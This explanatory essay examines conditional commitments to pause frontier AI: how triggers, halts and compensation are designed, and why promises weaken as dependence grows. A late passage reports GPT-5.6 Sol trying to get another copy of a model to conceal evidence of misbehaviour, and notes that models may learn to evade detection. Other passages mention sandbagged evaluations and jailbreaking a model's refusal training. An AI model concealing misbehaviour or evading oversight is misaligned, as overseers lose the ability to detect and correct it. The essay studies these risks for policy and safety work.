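# Conditional commitments to pause AI, made before dependence on it grows

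## What a conditional pause commitment is and why it would be made early

A conditional pause commitment is a promise, rule or agreement to halt some AI activity if a specified event occurs, and not resume it until a specified condition is met. A company can make one in a published policy, a legislature can write one into law, and several firms or states can make one with each other. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The triggering events are signs of serious danger, such as a model being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

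AI companies published the first policies containing conditional pause commitments in late 2023, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment as "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay its work until certain safeguards are in place. Governments took an interest the same year, and at a summit in Seoul sixteen companies pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In 2026 the idea appeared in shutdown bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act.

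### The parts of a commitment

A workable commitment specifies five things: what observable event or measurement triggers it, who declares that the trigger has occurred and orders the halt, what stops and how fast, who pays for the disruption, and what somebody must show before the halted work or service may resume.

Suppose a company sells an AI model that hospitals use to draft patient records. In March, when a dozen hospitals use it, the company signs an agreement with the health ministry. Every three months, a university laboratory will recruit forty volunteers with no training in biology and have them use the model to attempt a harmless imitation of the hardest steps in growing a dangerous virus. If more than four succeed, the head of the laboratory, not anyone at the company, declares the trigger met. The company then has 72 hours to switch the model off for every customer. Hospital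 staff go back to typing the records themselves, and the company pays for extra clerks from a fund it filled in advance. Service resumes once the company has added safeguards and two more tests, with new volunteers, have each ended with four or fewer successes.

In November seven volunteers succeed, and by now three hundred hospitals use the model. The halt will hurt, but nobody has to negotiate that week over whether seven successes justify it. If any one part of the commitment were missing, they would have to negotiate again. Without a named decision-maker, the company's managers can call the result a fluke. Without a fund, three hundred hospitals have a reason to lobby for delay. Without a restart condition, the company may resume after a token repair, or the halt may drag on for years because nobody has the authority to end it.

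### Training, release and service halts

In a service halt, like the one affecting the hospitals in the example, the company switches off or restricts a model that customers already use. In a release halt, it withholds a finished model from customers. In a training halt, it stops developing new models while existing ones stay in use. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, as the Carnegie Endowment primer describes it, set separate limits on release and development. The company rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could keep developing a model rated "high" but not release it, and could do neither with a model rated "critical".

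Who bears the burden of a pause depends on what is halted. A service halt disrupts customers from the first day, because work they had handed to the model stops. A release halt deprives the developer of expected sales, while customers keep what they have. A training halt falls mainly on developers, their investors and the suppliers who have built for them. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at about $900 billion, mostly for computing, with roughly half due by the end of 2030. The counterparties include Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, and some of the suppliers are also investors in Anthropic. Part of that computing power serves existing customers and would stay busy through a training halt. But a company that has committed to years of spending because it expects to sell better models has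 a strong reason to resist such a halt.

The halts also address different dangers. Stopping training doesn't make a model that hospitals already use any safer, and switching that model off leaves developers free to keep working on a more capable one. A commitment that names the wrong halt for its trigger can therefore be fully met without reducing the danger that triggered it.

### How much already depends on AI

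Dependence on an AI service is how much firms, governments and investors would lose without it, and it largely determines how much harm a halt in the service would do. The best regular measure of business use in the United States is a Census Bureau survey, which asks roughly 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and to 25.0% in the period ending November 1. The last figure is not strictly comparable because, as *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains, an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI from October 19. Willison also calculated that the share among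 firms with 250 or more employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys before the change.

AI use has grown slightly more than businesses expected. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December 2025 to early May 2026 expected to be using AI within six months.

Using AI is a much weaker condition than depending on it, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper built on a supplement to the same survey, found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The data run from November 2025 to January 2026, so the share may have changed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 86% used AI and 15%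 had fully integrated it into their core operations. Alumni of such a programme are not typical small businesses, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

Revenue is another measure, since it reflects what customers will pay. Anthropic put its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, at about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. One strong month can inflate the result, and Anthropic says nobody has independently verified it. Under standard accounting rules, its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace.

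OpenAI's figures are even less certain, because they reach the public through leaks. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors’*, then relayed a Financial Times report that put the September figure near $50 billion and a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was still about $50 billion by the end of November. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to one anonymous source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Ranking the two companies on these numbers would be unwise, partly because they have historically calculated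 revenue differently, according to the same article.

How fast dependence is growing matters more here than its exact level. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its customers now include more than half of the Fortune 500, each of which brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). For a company of that size $100,000 is trivial, and a customer who can move to a rival's model loses little when a single developer halts. The loss would be much larger if all the leading developers halted together. On this evidence, dependence in late 2026 is broad, mostly shallow and growing quickly, which is roughly the situation in which supporters of early commitments say they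 should be made.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument from timing is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he called it the dilemma of control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effect on the air in large cities.

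Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why resistance to controlling a new technology tends to grow as its effects become better known. The effects become visible only as people deploy the technology at scale and adjust their habits and institutions around it, and the same process creates constituencies with an interest in keeping it.

Parson thinks the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds, and decades of evidence support him. Industrial democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and later cleaned them up. Civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records even though their worst failures are hard to predict, because engineers and regulators built layers of precaution into the equipment and the routines. But Parson says regulation can safely lag, as it did with cars, only where the harm builds gradually and can still be reversed after the delay.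 The people who want pause commitments for AI mostly have sudden or irreversible harms in mind, and how much reassurance the record on smog offers depends largely on whether they are right. Parson also lists AI among the technologies that are hardest to control, because the term covers many different capabilities and developers can change what they do to avoid a rule.

### Deciding early and acting late

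A conditional commitment is meant to avoid the dilemma by separating the decision to pause from the pause itself. The parties make the decision while few people depend on the technology, and they pause only if the danger becomes evident.

An immediate pause burdens everyone now, whether or not the danger ever arrives, so it needs wide agreement that the danger is close. A conditional commitment needs less agreement, which the Carnegie Endowment primer presents as one of its main attractions. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year can sign the same text as people who expect them never to arrive, the primer argues, because the second group expects to have to do little more than testing.

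Deciding case by case, by contrast, wastes nothing on dangers that fail to appear, and it uses the best evidence available at the time. Its weakness is that officials have to interpret that evidence under pressure. Parson recounts an argument that Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters made about fisheries in 1993. They argued that nobody knows exactly how many fish a stock can lose, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve the doubt optimistically, so fleets overfish even where laws exist to restrain them. Test results on an AI model leave similar room for doubt. An official who has to interpret them for the first time while three hundred hospitals are waiting for the answer will be tempted to choose the reassuring interpretation.

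Still, a conditional commitment only partly escapes these problems. The parties need not know whether a harm will come, but they must know what its approach would look like well enough to write a trigger, which they can't do for a danger nobody has imagined. Karnofsky concedes this, and adds that noticing and reacting better may suit risks that build up through many small incidents more than committing in advance does. The pause itself would also still happen late, when greater dependence on AI makes it more disruptive. Deciding early does settle who will bear the losses and who will order the pause, but Parson's advice on early controls complicates even that. He argues that because regulators adopt such controls in partial ignorance, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redraw them as they learn. A commitment that can't be revised will probably end up aimed at the wrong danger, but letting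 its maker revise it at will would leave it with little force.

### Building the capacity to stop

Somebody must also be able to carry out the halt, so a related proposal is that governments should build the capacity to stop dangerous AI development well before they need it. The argument is that there is a fair chance that making very capable AI systems reliably do what their makers intend will prove difficult. If it does, and nobody has solved the problem in time, the remaining protection is not to build such systems. They might arrive within a few years, and a government cannot set up a competent agency from nothing in the middle of an emergency. It should therefore establish ways to monitor development now (registers of large training runs and of the chips that run them, and protection for whistleblowers), along with ways to stop it, such as licensing for the most advanced systems and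 a power to order a halt.

Some people who make this case still oppose a pause today, because they think a six-month pause with no institutions behind it would mostly postpone scheduled training runs. Companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods, so capabilities would jump when the pause ended. The size of the jump depends on how much chipmakers would cut their investment if they expected a long halt, which nobody knows well. If they cut deeply, there would be less spare computing power when the pause ended.

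Not everyone who fears dangerous AI wants governments to have the power to stop its development. Some would rather build trustworthy AI systems that defend against dangerous ones. Advocates of government capacity reply that this plan assumes a solution to the problem in doubt, which is how to make AI trustworthy. A harder objection to answer is that the regulator may judge badly or come to serve the largest companies it oversees. An agency that can stop a training run must tell dangerous projects from harmless ones using crude indicators, such as how much computing power a developer uses. Defenders propose a fast track for plainly harmless systems, such as weather models, and rules on conflicts of interest. Much of the disagreement over the proposal is about how good the agency would be, which is hard to settle because the agency does not yet exist and has no record to judge.

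## Why a promise to halt weakens as halting becomes costlier

An agency with the power to order a halt must still be willing to order it when the time comes, and a company that has promised to halt must still be willing to do so. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when its maker adopts it but its maker no longer prefers it when it is time to act.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will put up no dams or levees. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the expense, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Each official decision is the best one available at the time, so the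 problem can arise even if officials are not "stupid or evil" or short-sighted. It arises because nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of them influenced earlier choices. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem appears even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require a conflict of interest.

Governments face the same problem with patents and have largely solved it there. Once somebody has invented a drug, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone make it. But a government known to do this would get fewer inventions, so economists ask how long patents in general should last, and hardly anyone proposes deciding separately for each drug.

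In the hospital example, suppose that preventing the harm is worth 100 to the company. If the hospitals expect a halt, they keep some clerks on. Switching off the model then costs the company 80, so it goes ahead. If the hospitals expect the company to back down, they let their clerks go. Halting would then cost the company 160, because it would have to pay for far more emergency staff, so it backs down. In both cases the hospitals get the outcome they expected, and a single hospital can't change that outcome by keeping its clerks.

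### Precommitment

A precommitment is an act taken now that makes it harder for a later decision-maker to choose differently, or gives them more to lose by doing so. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the usual example, which comes from the *Odyssey*. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast.

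Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and arms control, first became interested in binding oneself as a way to influence other people. A negotiator who can't give way may get more than one who can. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it in practice for years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. The government on the flood plain needs this kind of binding because its plan works only if the builders believe it.

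Jon Elster made Ulysses the emblem of self-commitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). According to Verbeek (2007), Elster defines committing oneself as acting now to have fewer options later than one otherwise would. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, allows a second method: leaving the option open but attaching a penalty to it. Hernán Cortés used the first method when he sank his boats so that his men could not retreat. A dieter who authorises his boss to cut his pay by 5% for every kilo he gains uses the second. An AI company that publishes a pause policy also uses the second method, because it remains free to carry on and risks mainly its reputation.

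### A model of the promise

Let B be the value to the decision-maker of averting harm by halting, C what they lose by halting, and K what they lose by breaking the promise. Keeping the promise yields B − C and breaking it yields −K, so the promise fails when C exceeds B + K.

In the table, C starts at 20 and doubles every year. The table shows the smallest K that would make the promise hold, first with B fixed at 100 and then with B growing by 50% each year.

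| Year | C | K needed if B stays at 100 | B growing by half each year | K needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 225 | 0 |
| 4 | 160 | 60 | 338 | 0 |
| 5 | 320 | 220 | 506 | 0 |
| 6 | 640 | 540 | 759 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,180 | 1,139 | 141 |

With B fixed, the promise needs no penalty for the first three years, because the company would want to halt anyway. It needs a penalty of at least 60 in the fourth year and 220 in the fifth, so a fixed penalty of 100 is enough through the fourth year but not the fifth. A penalty of 540 is enough through the sixth year, but the seventh requires more than twice that. These numbers are invented, but annual doubling is not an extreme assumption if the cost of a halt follows revenue. Anthropic took in about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

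B may well rise too, because a more capable model can do more damage and a model with more users offers more opportunities for misuse. If B doubled every year along with C, the promise would never need a penalty. If B grew by 50% a year, the first failure would move from the fourth year to the seventh, and the gap would widen quickly after that. Over a long enough period, the outcome depends far more on which of the two grows faster than on their starting values. Nobody has good measurements of B or C for AI.

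### Whose costs and benefits

The model includes only the gains and losses that the decision-maker takes into account. Suppose a released virus would cost the public 1,000, and the company expects to bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost trade. Its B is then 100, so in the fourth year, when halting would cost it 160, it breaks a promise that carries no penalty. If nobody else lost anything from the halt, keeping the promise would have left society 840 better off.

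Now suppose the halt would also cost patients 900. The total cost is then 1,060, and halting does slightly more harm than good. So the public is sometimes better off if the company breaks its promise. Binding the company is worthwhile if it would otherwise ignore enough of the harm to other people, or if the prospect of a halt leads customers to prepare, which makes halting less costly. If neither is true, a penalty just forces the company to halt when halting does more harm than good.

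Decision-makers may be unwilling to halt an AI system for reasons other than money. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, describes people who recognise that they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it. Some would lose revenue, some run services that depend on the system, some answer to powerful investors, and some have staked their reputations on the project and resist evidence against it. These people still have the authority to halt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can keep both legal authority and physical access while intervention becomes steadily harder because it has no workable alternative.

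### Devices that make a promise bind

The most direct remedy is a penalty that grows with the company. Suppose revenue is 50 in the first year and doubles annually, so that the halt in the table always costs 40% of revenue. With B fixed at 100, the penalty must equal 15% of revenue in the fourth year, 27.5% in the fifth and about 34% in the sixth. A percentage penalty can therefore keep pace with the cost of halting, as a fixed sum can't, but its rate must keep rising towards 40%, which is a severe fine for any legislature to enact.

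A penalty for breaking the promise also requires somebody willing to impose it, and a promise to impose it can fail too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a similar problem between two countries that have agreed to restrain AI development. Each threatens to restart if the other cheats, but the threat is credible only if the strategic gain from restarting exceeds the added cost of development and the added risk of catastrophe. A regulator deciding whether to impose a ruinous fine on a company that three hundred hospitals rely on would face a comparable choice.

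Reputation is less dependable than a fine, because its value depends on what rivals do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. In the model, C rises because a halted company loses customers to rivals that carry on, and K probably falls because breaking a promise is less shameful once others have done it. A company can also rewrite a policy it wrote itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

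Delegation works differently, by substituting somebody else's B and C. The head of the university laboratory in the hospital example earns nothing from the model. If she puts the burden of a halt, in angry telephone calls, at 10 and the harm it averts at 100, she'll declare the trigger met in any year of the table, even without a penalty. But she must be independent. Sánchez-Cuenca notes that a company with tight control over its delegate will order her to break the promise for the same reasons it would have broken the promise itself. Yet the more independent she is, the less the people who appointed her can stop her from using that independence against them.

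Central banks are the best-studied case. In *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy*, Eijffinger and Schaling (1995) find that a central bank should be more independent when surprise inflation would bring greater benefits and is therefore more tempting. If the same holds for AI, whoever orders a halt should become more independent as dependence on AI grows. Delegated power can still be limited. When the US Congress gave the president power over tariffs in 1934, it capped any reduction at 50% and made the authority expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

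If developers have no way to back out of a promise to halt, the promise will hold however much they would lose by halting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can enforce rules on its use. For example, the chip might block computations above a certain size without a current licence. The chip's owner would be unable to back out only if the power to change the rules lay with a group of states instead of the owner. The proposed design still has unsolved technical problems, including how to resist tampering by governments.

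A law can't remove an option in this way. Sánchez-Cuenca points to Article 79 of the German constitution, which forbids amending certain other articles but could itself be amended by legislators. A law can, however, make the halt automatic unless enough people vote to cancel it. If cancelling takes a two-thirds vote, the halt goes ahead unless C exceeds B + K for two-thirds of the voters, and those who would rather avoid the question can keep the promise by doing nothing.

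Sánchez-Cuenca finds that whatever makes a binding rule hard to repeal usually makes it hard to pass. Voting rules can also help with this, by requiring a simple majority to pass a rule and a larger one to repeal it. Kydland and Prescott suggest delay instead, with new economic rules taking effect only two years after Congress passes them. Under such a delay, a company that wanted to escape the halt in the fourth year of the table would have to get the law changed in the second, when a halt still costs only 40 and there is less pressure to cancel it. But a company that expected the cost to rise could start lobbying early.

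The last device lowers C. In the fourth year, paying the company 60 to halt has the same effect as penalizing it 60 for continuing, since either makes halting as attractive as carrying on. A penalty that works is never paid, but someone must fund compensation at every halt. Compensation can also encourage the dependence that makes it necessary. A hospital that expects full repayment has no reason to keep its clerks, much as a family that expects levees has no reason to avoid the flood plain. Paying hospitals to stay prepared avoids this, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists preparations that would help: independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over.

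The type of halt also affects C. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an international regime that would prohibit large training runs but let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. If governments didn't trust the monitoring of AI chips, they might have to power the chips down so that inspectors could check them. Barnett warns that this would make restraint much more expensive, because it would also end the economic benefits of existing models.

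### The case against binding

All of these devices except the last can enforce a bad promise as well as a good one. The people who write a commitment know less than the people who later want to break it. Suppose that between March and November somebody develops a cheap vaccine against the virus in the test. The seven successes still meet the trigger, but the harm averted is now worth only 10. Because breaking the promise carries a penalty of 220, the company still halts at a cost of 160, which wastes 150.

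Ulysses could rely on his crew because he knew in advance which of his orders they should distrust. Companies and governments rarely know this. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) reports asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. *Binding the Self* (2023), an article on the ethics of such arrangements between people, offers a test. The earlier instruction has authority only if it is better than the later one at expressing values the person still holds. By that test, managers who want to cancel a halt because sales are good have a weak claim to be obeyed, while managers who have learned about the vaccine have a strong one. But the first group will say they have learned something too.

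Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, measure a commitment's strength by the cost of reneging on it, and treat that cost as a main reason why governments avoid strong commitments. Orphanides (1999), at the US Federal Reserve, found in a model of monetary policy that when discretion makes policy more flexible, adopting a rule is best only under certain circumstances. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if AI systems can bind themselves or their users, a commitment with no way out may prevent people from correcting a mistake when the stakes are high.

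A government that waits until more is known before binding itself may make a worse commitment. Sánchez-Cuenca recounts an objection from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that governments are usually already under pressure when they bind themselves. The pressures that push a government towards bad decisions also push it towards bad commitments. In Sánchez-Cuenca's example, a government that promises early to end subsidies to a loss-making mine does some good, but one that waits until the miners are in revolt ends up promising them more subsidies. A government that waits until half the economy runs on AI might likewise guarantee that the service will never stop.

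But the opportunity to commit may return. Sánchez-Cuenca cites work by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on seventeenth-century England, and describes a ruler who knows from experience that war will tempt him to seize money, so in peacetime he gives up the power to do so. A frightening AI incident might be followed by a similar period, when people remember the danger and the pressure has eased.

Uncertainty about the future can also support a stricter policy than a conditional commitment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and concludes that governments should set conservative limits now. Anyone who accepts that premise has reason to doubt that a conditional pause would be triggered in time. Whether this doubt justifies the losses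 from stopping immediately depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, which was the original disagreement.

### Escape clauses

A commitment can hold in ordinary circumstances but give way in extreme ones. In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss the banker only at some loss to itself. Most of the time, that loss is greater than what the government would gain by overriding the banker. In an extreme shock, the gain would be greater, so the banker expects to be dismissed for resisting and gives way first. Average inflation is lower than if the government set policy itself, and policy can still respond to a disaster.

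In the B, C, K model, the price of dismissal is K, which is deliberately set at a moderate level. With B at 100 and K at 150, the company would carry out a halt that cost 160. But it would break the promise during an epidemic if switching off the hospitals' model cost 500, and most people would probably want it to.

The analogy with central banks has a weakness here, because economic shocks come and go while dependence on AI has been rising. A fixed cost of dismissing a central banker can keep separating ordinary years from extreme ones. But in the table, a halt that costs 320 would be exceptional in the third year and is normal by the fifth, when a K of 150 no longer holds the company to its promise. The cost of using the clause therefore has to rise along with C, or using it gradually becomes normal.

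Escape clauses also weaken commitments before anyone uses them. In the hospital example, a halt costs 80 if the hospitals prepare for it and 160 if they don't. A penalty of 60 is enough to make the company halt even when the hospitals are unprepared. Knowing this, the hospitals prepare, and the company never comes close to paying the penalty. But if an escape clause lets the company out for 40, the hospitals can again correctly expect that if they all dismiss their clerks, the company will pay the 40 and keep the model running.

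A clause therefore does more damage the more confident customers are that somebody will use it. If the company can invoke the clause by itself, they'll be very confident. They would have less reason to count on it if the company had to apply to the health ministry and publish its evidence, and if any exemption lapsed after thirty days unless the ministry renewed it. The company could still seek an exemption for the vaccine by showing the ministry what had changed since March.

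### Binding oneself and binding others

The comparison between a person and a political body is old. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes Spinoza as saying that kings follow the example of Ulysses when they tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. Elster was once more sympathetic to this view of constitutions as self-binding. In the preface, he credits his change of mind largely to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster thinks the remark is too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

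Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates Seip's point with Sunday closing. A religious government that writes it into the constitution gives up nothing it wants, but binds shopkeepers and future governments. A pause commitment could work the same way if today's managers signed one that only their successors would ever have to honour, or if a leading developer supported a trigger that its rivals would reach first. In the model, the people who choose K would then not bear C, and they might set K too high. Their willingness to sign would be weak evidence that the commitment is good.

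Binding others can be legitimate. Most laws do it, and the public has a reasonable claim to bind a company whose product could harm it. But a commitment that binds others needs a justification they could accept, which Ulysses did not owe himself. Companies also differ from states in that courts and regulators can hold them to promises their managers have come to regret. Sánchez-Cuenca, following Elster, observes that nothing outside a political community can hold it to its word, and that a constitution is void once enough people decide it is.

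## Choosing what triggers a halt

Before a court or regulator can hold a company to a promise to halt, someone has to show that the trigger has occurred. In the hospital example, the head of the laboratory only has to count the volunteers who succeeded. Most dangers are harder to quantify. A good trigger is something people can observe before the harm happens and rarely observe when no harm is coming.

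### From a capability to a test and a safeguard

Two papers Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 are the natural starting point, although companies have revised their thresholds since. In the first, a primer, he calls the trigger a tripwire, meaning a capability that would make a model dangerous unless its developer added strong safeguards.

Karnofsky's main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and few of those people would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant experience. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing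 a catastrophically damaging weapon.

Nobody can test that directly without making weapons. The closest substitute is a volunteer trial like the one in the hospital example. In a quicker method, a human expert advises the volunteers by text chat. Researchers see where the advice helps most, then turn the transcripts into tasks for the model, such as diagnosing a problem from a photograph of a volunteer's work. The cheapest method is to give the model a biology exam. A model that fails is probably useless as an adviser, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

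To deal with models that pass the easy tests, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes pairing each tripwire with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within a year or so. If a model does well on these, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, so he thinks they should act as if it may well have it. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so a commitment can also require safeguards earlier, when easier tests suggest that a model is getting close.

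The safeguards needed depend on how the harm would happen. A terrorist might trick the model into ignoring its training to refuse, or steal the model weights and remove that training. The developer must therefore ensure that determined users reliably fail to extract the advice, and that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Hired attackers can test the first safeguard by trying to extract the advice. Security is harder to check, because a single weakness can defeat the other protections. A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep a copy of it.

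Karnofsky's other tripwires concern state weapons programmes, state cyber operations, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He looked for threats that developers could not remove cheaply and that had a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Ordinary fraud is a poor candidate, because banks would respond to early losses by improving their defences. He presents the list as educated guesses. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

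### How companies have revised their thresholds

In 2024 Karnofsky found that company thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation. One of OpenAI's, for example, depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance". The tests were also far easier than the dangerous task itself, which was good enough as long as models failed the tests.

Some thresholds have become more exact. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research had two versions: AI that could do the equivalent of all the work of a leading company's research teams at similar cost, or a dramatic acceleration from the pace of 2022–2024. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's current policy also has two routes and puts a number on the second. The company reaches the threshold if it makes as much progress in one year as it would make in two at a baseline pace. Automation, rather than extra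 staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration. Reaching the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to halt, but the company plans closer monitoring, security research and more testing.

OpenAI changed what its "high" risk threshold measures. Under its original framework, OpenAI could not release a model still rated "high" after safeguards. "High" now describes the model's capability, and OpenAI responds by adding safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and OpenAI releases them with safeguards it considers sufficient. A commitment to halt therefore has to state whether its threshold applies before or after safeguards.

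### Four kinds of trigger

A measured capability can trigger a halt before anyone is hurt, because developers can test a model before customers get it. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a test required only at release would miss that period. The developer usually runs the tests, sometimes with outside testers, and can keep a score low by prompting the model with little effort or withholding useful tools. Karnofsky proposes having skilled people try hard to get the best performance out of the model, which requires somebody to check how hard they tried.

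An incident is easier for outsiders to see. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim may notice and has no reason to protect the developer. Incidents also persuade people in a way test scores may not. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in response to several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. Other AI companies supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. People can disagree about what the same incident justifies, which is a reason to decide on the response beforehand.

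But an incident trigger usually takes effect after some harm has happened, which may be tolerable for fraud but not for a released virus. Counting near misses would trigger a halt earlier, but many of them happen inside the company, where only its own staff can see them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, learned from OpenAI about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to tell another running copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI could find and report such behaviour, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If every reported near miss led to a halt, a company would have a reason to stop looking for them. A statute can list the incidents that count, but developers will then have a reason to describe events so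 that they fall outside the list.

A trigger based on the rate of progress is meant to warn of dangers that nobody has yet identified. If AI makes AI research much faster, new capabilities may arrive before anyone has written tests for them. But the data needed to measure this rate are inside the company. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. An index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

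Even the central estimate depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and now rises by 19, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and a normal rate was 12 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.6. METR raised this possibility, and added that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where improvement may be faster than elsewhere. The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A company bound by a measure that counts only released models could slow the apparent pace by delaying its releases.

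Anthropic's threshold shows how late such a trigger can be. The company told prospective investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it occurred. Benchmark trends lag because the research behind a model is done before anyone can test it. Anthropic's policy therefore also counts a doubling that it expects. On November 10, 2026, the company announced that, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the public hasn't seen enough of the forecasts behind this decision to judge whether it is right.

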